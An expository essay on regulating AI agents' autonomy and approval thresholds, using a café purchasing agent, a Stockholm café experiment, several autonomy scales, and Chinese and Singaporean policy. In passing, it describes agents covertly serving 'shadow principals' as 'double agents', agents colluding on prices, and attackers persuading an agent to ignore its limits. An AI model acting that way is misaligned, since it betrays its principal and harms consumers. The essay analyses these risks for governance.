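# How much autonomy an AI agent or platform may be given, and which of its decisions its principal must approve

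## Principals, platforms and agents: what is being regulated

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions to reach a goal someone else has set. A chatbot asked about coffee beans returns a list of roasters, while an agent can compare the roasters' prices, place an order, pay, and put the delivery in a calendar. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) treats January 2025 as a turning point, when OpenAI released Operator, a program that typed, clicked and scrolled through a web browser to order groceries and book flights.

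The owner of a small café might sign up with an online purchasing platform. A platform here means both a service that runs agents for principals and the company behind it, which may have its own interests. The platform's agent monitors the café's stock, reorders milk, beans and cups, chooses suppliers, pays their invoices and renegotiates supply contracts when they are due for renewal. This saves the owner several hours a week, but it also means that software spends her money and makes promises in her name.

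In April 2026 the AI safety start-up Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini model, in charge of a café in Stockholm. It had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run the place at a profit, be friendly and work out the details itself. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, relays an Associated Press account of the first weeks. The agent set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff, secured permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, part of it on setting up. In November,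 according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, most days brought fewer than ten purchases, and on many of them the charges for running the model equalled or exceeded the takings. One experimental café cannot show how common such mistakes are, but the ones it made were mundane, individually inexpensive and easy to miss until the goods were delivered.

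### How an agent acts

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes features that agents commonly share. They plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that the user defines. An agent is built around a language model, which by itself only produces text. The developer adds instructions, a memory that stores information from earlier work, and tools, which are connections to other systems such as a stock database, a wholesaler's ordering page or a payment service.

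In the café, the steps are roughly as follows. The model breaks the goal "keep the café stocked" into smaller tasks and requests a reading from the stock database. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result. The model compares the figure with last week's sales, then requests an order for forty litres of milk, and then a payment. The cycle repeats until the goal is met or something stops it. An early error can affect later steps. IMDA gives the example of an invented inventory figure that leads to orders for far too much stock, or too little.

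Some agents need no purpose-built connections. A computer-use agent operates a browser and a desktop as a person would, so it can do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen. That makes its possible actions much harder to list in advance.

An agent's text becomes action through its tools, so tools are the natural place to set a limit. The café owner can instruct the agent in writing not to spend more than €500 at a time, or the platform can issue a payment card that declines any charge above €500. IMDA prefers the second kind of limit, at least for riskier actions, because an agent may lose track of a written instruction or an attacker may persuade the agent to ignore it.

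### The parties a rule can address

Several parties are involved in a single order of milk, and whoever writes a rule must choose which of them it binds. IMDA sets out a simplified chain from model developers to end users. The chain looks like this when applied to the café, with outsiders added:

| Party | In the café example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | What the agent is able to do, and much of how it behaves |
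| Platform provider | The purchasing service | Which tools the agent gets, the default limits, what the owner sees |
| Deploying organisation | The café as a business | Whether to use the agent, for which tasks, with how much money |
| User | The owner, or a shift manager | Daily instructions and answers to the agent's requests |
| Outsiders | Suppliers, rival cafés, customers | Only their own side of any deal |

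One party may fill several of these roles. The café is both principal and deploying organisation, and its owner is usually the user as well. In a hospital or a bank those would be different people, and the user who clicks "approve" may have had no say in what the agent can access. IMDA also distinguishes companies that provide agent platforms from those that build finished applications on them, and lists tool providers separately. If a purchasing service does all of this itself, the owner has only one counterparty, though she may still not know whose model the service uses.

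The wholesaler may have an agent too. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic study of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues call any buyer or seller that deploys an agent a principal. Two agents may then negotiate the price of oat milk while neither principal is monitoring them.

People outside the principal-agent relationship need separate attention because the principal's consent does not protect them. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, stress that agency law has always dealt with three parties: the principal, the agent and the third party with whom the agent deals. If principals could keep the good bargains their agents struck and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely deal with an agent. Kolt also considers people outside the contract, such as consumers who would be harmed if agents working for competing sellers learned to collude on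 prices. Requiring sellers to approve those prices would be unlikely to protect consumers, because the sellers would benefit from them.

### Capability, authority and autonomy

An agent's capability, authority and autonomy are easy to confuse. Its capability is what it is able to do. Its authority is what it is allowed to do, meaning the systems it may use, the money it may spend and the kinds of action it may take. Its autonomy is how much it does without involving its principal.

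An employee who could do a job alone may still have to ask before doing it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to AI systems, using a scheme developed at ExxonMobil. Under the scheme, an organisation first rates what a system can do, which sets the upper limit on its autonomy, and then decides how much autonomy to allow. Zheng and colleagues apply it to one of the company's data engineering agents, which scored high on capability but received a lower level of permitted autonomy because of the risks, the difficulty of undoing its actions and the readiness of the organisation. A less capable system may get more freedom than a more capable one if it works within a narrow task.

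*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can write a valid order to a stockbroker but is not permitted to place one. An agent's authority also changes with the setting, even when its capability stays the same. In *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, a robot fit to work unsupervised in a warehouse is not automatically allowed to do so in a care home.

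IMDA instead distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space depends on the agent's tools and the permissions attached to them. IMDA also calls it "authority" or "capabilities", which blurs the distinction that Zheng and colleagues care about. But treating autonomy as a separate axis is useful, because authority and autonomy vary independently. In IMDA's examples, one software agent may search and read any file to diagnose a fault without asking, but cannot change anything or reach outside systems. Another may browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure.

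Suppose the café's agent may buy only milk and paper cups, from one supplier, for at most €150 a week, and never contacts the owner about it. It has little authority but high autonomy. If it instead has access to the café's bank account and every supply contract, but the owner must approve each order and each change of terms, it has wide authority and very little autonomy. Most people would feel safer with the first arrangement, probably rightly, because it can cost the café at most €150 a week. The safety of the second depends on how carefully the owner reads what she approves.

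The Stockholm gloves are another example. Andon Labs had allowed its agent to order supplies, so this kind of purchase was within its limits. A tighter budget for miscellaneous items would have prevented it, and asking a human first might have too.

The separation is useful to lawmakers. Capability changes with each new model, and Zheng and colleagues warn that definitions tied to particular model abilities soon go out of date. Authority and autonomy are settings, and a rule can hold whoever chose them to that choice. Scales for grading autonomy already exist, though they do not all measure the same thing.

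### Why delegation goes wrong

The café owner's difficulty, which economists call the principal-agent problem, is older than software. A person who delegates a task gives up some control over how it is done, and whoever does it may have other aims. A human purchasing manager, for example, might favour a supplier who buys him lunch. He also knows better than his employer how good he is when she hires him and, afterwards, how hard he looked for a better price. She could check, but that takes time, and she hired him to save time. Kolt explicitly describes this dilemma, in which tight control undoes the value of delegating.

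An AI agent does not want perks such as free lunches and, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, gets nothing out of being paid. It can still act differently from how the principal wants, sometimes because she cannot put all her preferences into words and sometimes because it misreads the words she used. Shahidi and colleagues expect more trouble when the principal cares about more things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, whereas a buyer has views on schools, commuting, noise and the kitchen. Reordering paper cups is like selling a house in this respect, while choosing a coffee supplier is more like buying one, because it involves taste, reliability, price and perhaps a ten-year friendship.

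Kolt also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that a system pursuing a stated objective often pushes whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme. If an owner asks only for the lowest price per cup, the agent may buy a year's supply.

Kolt doubts that old remedies such as bonuses and penalties will work on software, or that people can supervise a system that acts faster than they can follow. Desai and Riedl are less worried, because they regard an agent as software that reaches the world through technical interfaces, which can block an act outright. That is arguably a firmer restraint than any the law has over a human agent. This is plainly true of the café's payment card, which declines payments over its limit whatever the agent's incentives. But the card will pay for a €400 order within its limit whether the order is sensible or foolish, so Kolt's doubts remain for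 those choices.

### Actual authority

Lawyers ask what the agent in this relationship was entitled to do. Under the common law of agency, the judge-made rules on acting for others, they start with the agent's actual authority. This covers what the principal expressly told the agent to do and what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, based on the principal's words and the circumstances.

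Desai and Riedl explain implied authority with an office errand. At three in the afternoon, a manager gives an assistant a document that must reach a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning, says it is urgent, and picks up the phone without mentioning couriers or prices. The assistant pays a courier $150, although other carriers would have charged $100 or $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because a reasonable person with that deadline and no further guidance could have believed the manager consented.

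An instruction to "keep us stocked" works similarly. It covers buying milk, and very likely covers buying it from a more expensive supplier when the usual one has run out. It doesn't clearly cover signing a two-year contract at a fixed price, and a careful human purchaser would ask first. Kolt notes that the common law sometimes requires an agent to seek clarification.

All this applies to AI agents only by analogy. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative 2006 summary of American agency law, computer programs are instruments of the people who use them and cannot be agents in the legal sense. Kolt points out that the *Restatement* takes this position "at present" and that some scholars already disagree. The test also depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and researchers have no settled way to establish what an AI system "knows". The analogy still shows where written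 limits stop covering an agent's decisions, even if the law must settle separately who pays when an agent oversteps those limits.

### Whose agent is it?

Someone other than the principal usually builds the agent, and Shahidi and colleagues sort agents by who supplies them. A "bring-your-own" agent is one the principal provides, as when the café owner subscribes to a general assistant and sends it to several wholesalers' sites with her instructions. A "bowling-shoe" agent, such as the purchasing platform's, is one the platform provides, as a bowling alley provides shoes.

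Her own assistant could compare offers across platforms, keep her preferences private and move with her if she changed supplier. It would also cost more to set up and maintain, and a platform might slow it down or block it. The platform's own agent works from the first day and uses data that outsiders can't see, but it may also steer orders to suit the platform, ignore better offers elsewhere and make it hard to leave.

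Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, call the parties behind such steering "shadow principals", and an agent that quietly serves them a "double agent". If one wholesaler pays the platform a commission, the platform has a reason to rank that wholesaler first, and an owner who sees only a completed order has little chance of noticing. Stocker and Lehr include model providers and advertisers among the possible shadow principals, so an agent that the owner brings herself could also serve one. Shahidi and colleagues expect her own agent to be better aligned with her than the platform's, which seems right as a matter of degree. Both works argue from economic theory, and how often agents steer in this way has yet to be measured.

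The platform's influence over the owner's decision matters for any rule that relies on her approval. When the platform's agent asks her to confirm a new supplier, the platform has worded the question and chosen which alternatives she sees, and it may profit from her answer.

A regulator looking at the café therefore has three questions to settle. The first is how much autonomy the agent may have, and whether the answer changes once it can renegotiate contracts as well as reorder milk. The second is which decisions need the owner's explicit approval beforehand, which might include using a new supplier, making a payment above some sum, or entering a commitment that lasts beyond the season. The third is what continuing oversight she must keep, meaning what she must be able to see, correct and stop, and what the platform must provide so that she can. IMDA accepts that people cannot continuously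 watch everything agents do at scale. The fewer approvals a rule requires, the more it must rely on limits set beforehand and checks made afterwards.

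## Levels of autonomy and how to measure them

A legal limit on autonomy is usable only if two inspectors examining the same agent put it at the same level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and much later work draws on the paper.

The word "designed" means that autonomy is a choice. A developer can use the same model and tools to build an agent that asks before every click or one that never asks. Involvement comes in degrees, from direct control to light supervision. The "user" is whoever makes the initial request, human or machine. If that is the café's shift manager, the agent could involve the manager constantly without ever involving its principal, the owner, so a rule meant to protect principals has to count the owner's involvement.

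### The café at five levels

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role the user plays. They describe a single agent at all five levels, keeping the model, tools and request the same. The café's purchasing agent can be described in the same way. Suppose the owner asks it to keep the café stocked through the summer.

At level 1 she is the **operator**. She decides what to buy and when. When she asks, the agent works out last week's milk consumption or fills in the wholesaler's form. It may offer suggestions unprompted, but it doesn't act on them until she agrees, and it leaves matters of taste to her. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to learn a skill.

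At level 2 she is a **collaborator**. The agent drafts a purchasing plan and she edits it directly. She might order the coffee herself and leave the milk and cups to the agent. They work in parallel, and both can see the progress. If the agent gets stuck in a loop comparing napkin prices, she can take over the half-finished order.

At level 3, she is a **consultant**. The agent now plans and places most orders, and asks her for knowledge or preferences it lacks, such as whether she expects tourists in August. She can pause it and request changes, but she may not be able to edit an order herself.

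At level 4 she is an **approver**, and the agent contacts her only when it meets an obstacle or wants to do something consequential. It may need a password, or her consent to a payment above a sum she set in advance. If the dairy closes down, a level 4 agent picks a new one and asks her to confirm, whereas a level 3 agent would first ask what she wants from a new dairy.

At level 5 she is an **observer**. She can read the activity log and press an emergency switch that stops everything, but she cannot reject an individual order or change the plan. If a supplier rejects the agent's login, the agent finds another supplier. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents usually outweigh the benefits. They make exceptions for closed environments such as simulations, and for work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

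The levels combine how often the agent consults the user with what the user can do without being asked, and these can vary independently. For example, a platform that never asks the owner anything but lets her cancel any order from her phone seeks less involvement than a level 4 agent and gives her more control than level 5 allows. Many real products probably work this way. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five levels but relaxes the last one, so that the human monitors "and can intervene". A statute that used the term "level 5" would have to specify which version applies.

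### Scales built on other principles

Scales for grading automation are much older than language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers share control of remotely operated underwater vehicles, and most later scales derive from its ten levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of agents that companies build in-house, traces the history of these scales from there through the levels of driving automation to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which it adopts. During this period, human-factors researchers found a single scale too coarse and graded four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A café with automatic fridge sensors and an owner who types every order herself is fully automated in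 gathering information but manual in carrying out the action.

Around the time of its 2012 study *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop trying to define levels of autonomy and look instead at how autonomy supports specific capabilities. Recent authors have mostly continued to define levels, though on different principles.

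Singapore's regulator works with four degrees of human involvement, which IMDA adapted from Feng and colleagues:

- The agent proposes and the human operates, approving every action.
- Agent and human collaborate. The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the human can take over or pause it at any time.
- The agent operates and the human approves, but only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount.
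- The agent operates and the human observes, possibly with an audit afterwards.

The second degree merges the collaborator and the consultant, which makes the scale easier to apply. IMDA also considers the agent's instructions, so an agent that follows a detailed procedure has less autonomy than one told to use its own judgment, even if neither ever asks for approval. An agent that orders forty litres of milk every Monday by a fixed procedure would rank high under Feng and colleagues' definition but fairly low on IMDA's second measure. That measure is closer to what people ordinarily mean by autonomy, but it is harder to check because an inspector has to judge how much discretion the instructions leave.

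Zheng and colleagues' ExxonMobil scheme separates capability from permission and ties the permitted level to the accountability an organisation will accept. They criticise Feng and colleagues for offering no procedure to assess what an agent can do or the possible consequences of a given level. In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, assessors grade capability from C1 to C5, then look for a permitted level, from A1 to A5, whose risk is acceptable. If an application is too risky even at A1, it goes back for redesign.

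At A1, a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time. At A2, it gives advice and people do all the acting, so a failure is bad advice. At A3, it acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to reverse it or a way to limit the damage. At A4, people set goals and limits but approve no individual step, and failures tend to come from the design. At A5, people set only policies, and a failure is one of governance. A company unwilling to answer for design failures should stop at A3, and Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stop there. One of their examples is a system that helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company runs it at A2 because wrongly sized equipment is hard to remove from a well.

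This changes which levels the café's decisions fall under. An unapproved milk order could count as A3 if the wholesaler accepts cancellations until six in the evening, but an unapproved two-year supply contract would belong at A4 or above, even though the owner is involved in neither decision.

Safin and Balta treat reversibility separately from autonomy, because whether an action can be undone depends on the action and the system it affects, not on who approved it. They cross the five levels of autonomy with five levels of "agency", which is close to what an agent's authority covers. From lowest to highest, the agency levels are reasoning over supplied text, safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to undo, and commitments such as payments and official filings. An agent that scans new legislation and posts summaries can therefore run with almost no supervision,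 while one that files procurement contracts by itself faces the highest barriers. Safin and Balta sketch curves of equally workable combinations of autonomy and agency, but state that the curves don't represent a formal relationship.

How to grade an action is open to argument. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, an agent in a public office emails incoming documents to the responsible unit. They class this as reversible because the recipient will notice a misdirected document. IMDA, by contrast, uses email to outside parties as its example of an action that is hard to reverse.

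| Scale | What moves an agent up | The highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role shrinks | The user watches and holds an off switch |
| IMDA | Fewer steps need human approval | A human observes, perhaps auditing later |
| Zheng and colleagues | The organisation accepts accountability for more | The organisation sets policies and the agent decides |
| Safin and Balta | Less human involvement on one axis, further-reaching actions on the other | The agent makes commitments while a human monitors |

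The same level number can mean different things on different scales. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification of agents, places the open-source assistant OpenClaw as high as L4 on a scale from the European think tank interface, where L4 agents break down complex goals and carry them out from start to finish. On Feng and colleagues' scale, level 4 agents seek approval for consequential actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, includes only agents that perform most tasks independently but rely on the principal for critical decisions. It equates this with Feng and colleagues' level 2, though the description seems closer to level 3 or 4. Specialists can thus differ by a level or two over one sentence, and companies with money at stake will too.

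### One agent at several levels

IMDA reports on Dayos, a software company that built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer. For these, the agent proposes a fix, the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

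This agent can't sensibly be given a single level. Even the password resets have two levels, since the employee is an approver and the company is closer to an observer. The café's agent would also operate at several levels if it bought milk unasked, sought approval for new suppliers and consulted the owner about contracts. The obvious remedy is to assign a level to each class of action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) does this by looking for the point where expected harm and the cost of review balance. Under the scheme in *Soei* (2026), a coding agent earns a level for each class of task by meeting set standards of evidence, and automatically loses it if, say, a model upgrade pushes an error measure past its threshold.

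Some arrangements cannot be ranked by how much autonomy they give an agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats authority, including autonomy, as having many dimensions, so one arrangement may be looser in some respects and tighter in others. Suppose one café lets its agent spend up to €500 without approval, but only with known suppliers, while another lets its agent spend up to €100 without approval with any supplier. Neither agent has more autonomy in any useful sense, and a single number would hide the difference between them.

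An agent's level can also depend on its own judgment. The public office in Safin and Balta's example considered having an expert approve every forwarded document, but the designers dropped that step as the software became more accurate. The agent now sends documents by itself when it is confident (level 5) and refers the rest to an expert (level 4). *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) likewise uses a scale on which agents above a certain level decide when to hand control back. This is efficient, but a badly calibrated agent can be confident when it is wrong, and it will then have the most autonomy.

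### The approver who always says yes

In practice, approvers seldom refuse. If the owner receives forty approval requests in July and approves them all without reading them, her suppliers receive the same orders as they would from a level 5 agent, only a little later. Feng and colleagues list such rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4. They also point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning money by itself is about as risky as one that needs none.

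The two levels still differ in a way that matters to the owner, because level 4 leaves a record of her consent that the platform may cite when something goes wrong. Anyone who classifies the platform by its design alone would credit her with control she isn't exercising, and might also blame her for the failure.

Users can also change the level of autonomy a product was designed with. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users were still monitoring the agent, since they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. The same product therefore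 ran at different levels of autonomy depending on the user. A rule that caps autonomy would have to apply to the loosest setting a user can choose, because users can change the default.

### When the user is another agent

Feng and colleagues allow a user to be an AI system, so an agent can have an attentive user with no human involved. Suppose the purchasing platform splits the work between a coordinating agent and a payment agent. The payment agent asks the coordinator to approve every invoice, so it sits at level 4 or lower. If the coordinator never asks the owner, the café as a whole has an agent at level 5.

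Safin and Balta describe delegation to sub-agents as a way to raise a system's effective autonomy, because an agent takes over a step that a person used to handle. They add that delegation makes mistakes harder to trace. Zheng and colleagues insist on rating the capability of the combined system, since several modest agents can together do what none could alone. Autonomy should also be rated for the whole system, by how often a decision anywhere in the chain comes back to the owner or to someone she has chosen to answer on her behalf.

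### Inspecting the code

One way to measure an agent's autonomy is to examine how its developers set it up. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. The researchers never ran the agents, which kept costs low and meant the agents could do no harm during the test.

Three researchers scored the autonomy of ten applications as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two attributes concern impact: the actions the agent can take and how far its environment confines it. The other three concern oversight: whether its interactions follow a fixed course or can continue without limit, whether it consults a human, and whether anyone can see what it is doing. Many scores come directly from a line of code. For example, AutoGen's human input setting has three values, which make an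 agent ask after every step, run until someone tells it to stop, or never wait for anyone. Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy score on human consultation, and eight did on actions.

The raters' agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Cihon and colleagues call this substantial. Agreement was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools that the framework's settings do not reveal. A regulator could probably use the score for human involvement, but agreement on actions is too low to support a penalty.

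The setting for human input can also be misleading. An agent that asks for input after every step may still continue without it if the developer has set up an automatic reply after a delay, so silence counts as approval. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user while a dozen others work without the user seeing them. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and conclude that the answer might depend on which actions need approval. A more basic obstacle for the purchasing platform is that an inspector would need access to its code.

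### Testing how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step but object that it misses the interaction between user and agent. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a standby user, human or AI, helps the agent through a set of tasks. It runs as follows:

1. The evaluators choose a threshold *T*, such as a minimum share of tasks completed correctly.
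2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches *T*, it is a level 5 agent.
3. If it falls short, the user adds the involvement typical of level 4, such as approvals and refusals, and the agent tries again.
4. The user becomes more involved each round, moving to level 3 and below, until the agent reaches *T*.
5. The evaluators read the record of what the user did in the successful round and assign the matching level.

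To save money, evaluators can start at the level they expect and move up or down from there. The result is the highest level *k* for which *s(k)* ≥ *T*, where *s(k)* is the agent's success rate with the involvement typical of level *k* and *T* is the threshold.

Suppose the task is to run a simulated café's purchasing for a month, and *T* is 90% of orders correct. The agent gets 82% right alone and 93% with a user who approves or refuses its larger orders, so the evaluators put it at level 4. The platform then installs a better model, which gets 91% right alone, and the agent moves to level 5. Its settings haven't changed, and it still asks the owner before every payment above €200. If the evaluators had set *T* at 95%, they would have put the original agent at level 3 or lower, even though its behavior would have been the same.

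The procedure therefore finds the least help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. But Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They write that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, yet the test they describe measures the involvement it *requires*. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and this test comes close to doing the same. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) explicitly defines autonomy in terms of capability, as the most complex task an agent can reliably handle without human assistance. Such a measure is useful for deciding how much autonomy an agent could manage, and in Zheng and colleagues' scheme it would help to set the upper limit.

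### Measuring how much involvement an agent seeks

A regulator who wants to protect the café owner needs to know how often the agent will consult her, and about which decisions. This can differ from how much help the agent needs. A very capable agent may ask about every carton of milk because its developer was cautious. More worryingly, an agent may need help and not ask for it. The Stockholm café's agent, which ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, would presumably have failed the unassisted round and received a low level, although it was placing orders with a great deal of freedom. Feng and colleagues want their evaluation to support certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a low level on this agent's certificate would be falsely reassuring.

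A better test would add situations to the simulated month in which the agent should ask its owner before acting, such as an unknown supplier with a good offer, an order just over the owner's limit, or a contract that renews automatically. The evaluators would record how often the agent stopped to ask in each situation, whether it waited for an answer, and what it did when none came. They would repeat the month with an owner who replies slowly and another who approves everything, to see whether the agent learns to ask less. Much of this data could come from the records that an assisted evaluation already produces, if evaluators look at the agent's requests as well as its score.

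Anthropic's study gives a rough picture of what agents ask users for in ordinary use. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it was most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and only 11% were to get approval before an action. On Feng and colleagues' scale, much of this is the behaviour of a level 3 agent, which consults its user, and a regulator who counted only approval requests would miss most of these consultations.

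The study also suggests that the autonomy agents exercise can change separately from their capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which points to users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks as part of the cause. These numbers come from one company's account of its own product, mostly used for programming, and Claude did much of the classifying. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the estimate that 73% of actions had a human in the loop is an upper bound.

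Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice depends on the model, the product and the user together, and that tests before release cannot fully capture it. The purchasing platform could use its own logs to produce comparable figures for each café: how many orders the agent placed, how many it raised with the owner first, and how often it went ahead without a reply. The owner would need a way to check these figures, since the platform may earn more when its agent consults the owner less often.

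## Which decisions need the principal's approval

How often an agent consults its principal means little unless we also know which decisions it brings to her. An agent could ask the café owner about every carton of milk and then sign a two-year coffee contract without asking her. The approval threshold is the line beyond which a decision needs the principal's explicit approval. It is now government policy in China that someone should set such a threshold.

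### China's three classes of decision

On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and the country's economic planning commission and industry ministry jointly published the Implementation Opinions on AI agents. In the English translation that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between "decisions reserved exclusively for users, decisions requiring user authorization, and autonomous agent decisions". Users must keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority" over what the agent does on its own, and the agent may not go beyond what the user has authorised.

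A commentary by Meng, a lawyer, in *Innovation & Regulation as Inseparable Objectives* translates the passage slightly differently, putting "such as" before the three classes, which would make them examples rather than a complete list. Meng also links the item to China's Personal Information Protection Law, which already requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair and lets people refuse them. The final say in item 6 goes further, because an agent carries out decisions as well as recommending them.

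The Opinions are a policy document, not a statute. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes them as a concrete measure to carry out the "AI+" initiative. The State Council launched that programme in August 2025, aiming for over 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027. The official English notice, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the Opinions "implementation guidelines". Legislation may follow, and Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, expects policy documents and later laws to settle the common legal questions together, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

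Item 6 of the Opinions requires boundaries but does not assign any decision to a class or mention a sum of money, which is hard to reconcile with Meng's belief that the Opinions already give companies clear boundaries and a basis for enforcement. Under item 11, regulators will decide which uses are permissible in sensitive sectors, while office work and entertainment rely more on self-assessment and industry rules. A café's purchasing would probably fall into the second group, which leaves the platform to set the boundaries. Judging by its published commitments, the industry has not set them either. In November 2026 Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and other organisations launched a self-discipline convention on agents. The eight measures listed in ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) range from verification to user protection,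 but none sorts decisions into classes.

The wording is unclear on two points that matter for the café. "Authorization" could mean approving each new supplier, or giving one permission in January that covers every new supplier that year. It's also unclear what a final say over autonomous actions means once the agent has acted. If it has paid a wholesaler who gives no refunds, the owner has nothing left to decide. Either the agent may not take irreversible actions alone, or the owner's final say covers only what it does next. Barring the agent from taking irreversible actions alone protects her better, but it would then need her approval for many ordinary payments.

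### Sorting the café's decisions

Nothing in the Opinions dictates the sorting below, but it is one that a careful owner might choose.

| Decision | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder milk and cups from a known supplier, within a weekly budget | Agent alone | Frequent and cheap, and she would almost never refuse |
| Move a delivery or cancel a duplicate order | Agent alone | Easy to put right |
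| Buy from a new supplier | Agent, with her authorisation | She may know something about the supplier that the agent doesn't |
| Place an order far larger than usual | Agent, with her authorisation | A mistake is more likely and costs more |
| Replace an ingredient with another brand | Agent, with her authorisation | Allergens could harm customers |
| Send sales figures to a wholesaler | Agent, with her authorisation | She can't take them back |
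| Sign or renew a contract that outlasts the season | Agent, with her authorisation | It binds the café after her needs may have changed |
| Borrow money or give a personal guarantee | Owner only | She could lose far more than the purchasing budget |
| Drop the roaster she has bought from for ten years | Owner only | It ends a relationship that may matter to her beyond the price |
| Raise the agent's own spending limit | Owner only | Otherwise the limit restrains nothing |

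The line between the last two classes is harder to draw, because in both the owner must agree and the agent may do the paperwork. She can approve a new dairy by accepting a proposal, but she should decide for herself whether to drop the roaster before the agent drafts a letter she could send with one click.

Valente (2026), in *The Interposition Problem*, tries to define this reserved class. The essay is one contributor's post on a European Commission discussion site, not a Commission position. Valente sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them, how much is at stake, whether they express something essential about the user, and whether there is time to review them. For Valente, actions that are fully irreversible and also express something essential about the user form a "non-delegable core", which an agent may never carry out autonomously, even if the user consents. This core includes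 ending significant professional relationships, making high-stakes public statements, and taking irreversible medical decisions.

The core varies between owners. It includes irrevocable payments above a threshold that the user specifies, so an owner who sets the threshold at a million euros effectively removes payments from the core. What matters to a business's identity also differs. Coffee may be central to one café's reputation but secondary at another that people visit for the cake. A law could sensibly reserve a few decisions for every principal, such as raising the agent's limits, and let each owner add to the list.

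Agents will also face decisions that nobody thought to classify. IMDA advises organisations to block an action by default if no approval policy covers it, or if the people who should approve it are unreachable. The Stockholm agent's permit application for outdoor seating might have been such a case. Blocking by default is safer, but it will cause some missed deadlines.

### Singapore's checkpoints

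IMDA's guidance for organisations does not create fixed classes. It suggests four grounds for placing a checkpoint, a point in the agent's work where a human must approve before it continues:

- High stakes, which include editing sensitive data, final decisions in fields such as healthcare and law, and anything that may trigger liability.
- Irreversibility, for example permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
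- Unusual behaviour, such as using a system outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- The user's own boundaries, such as a limit on the size of a purchase.

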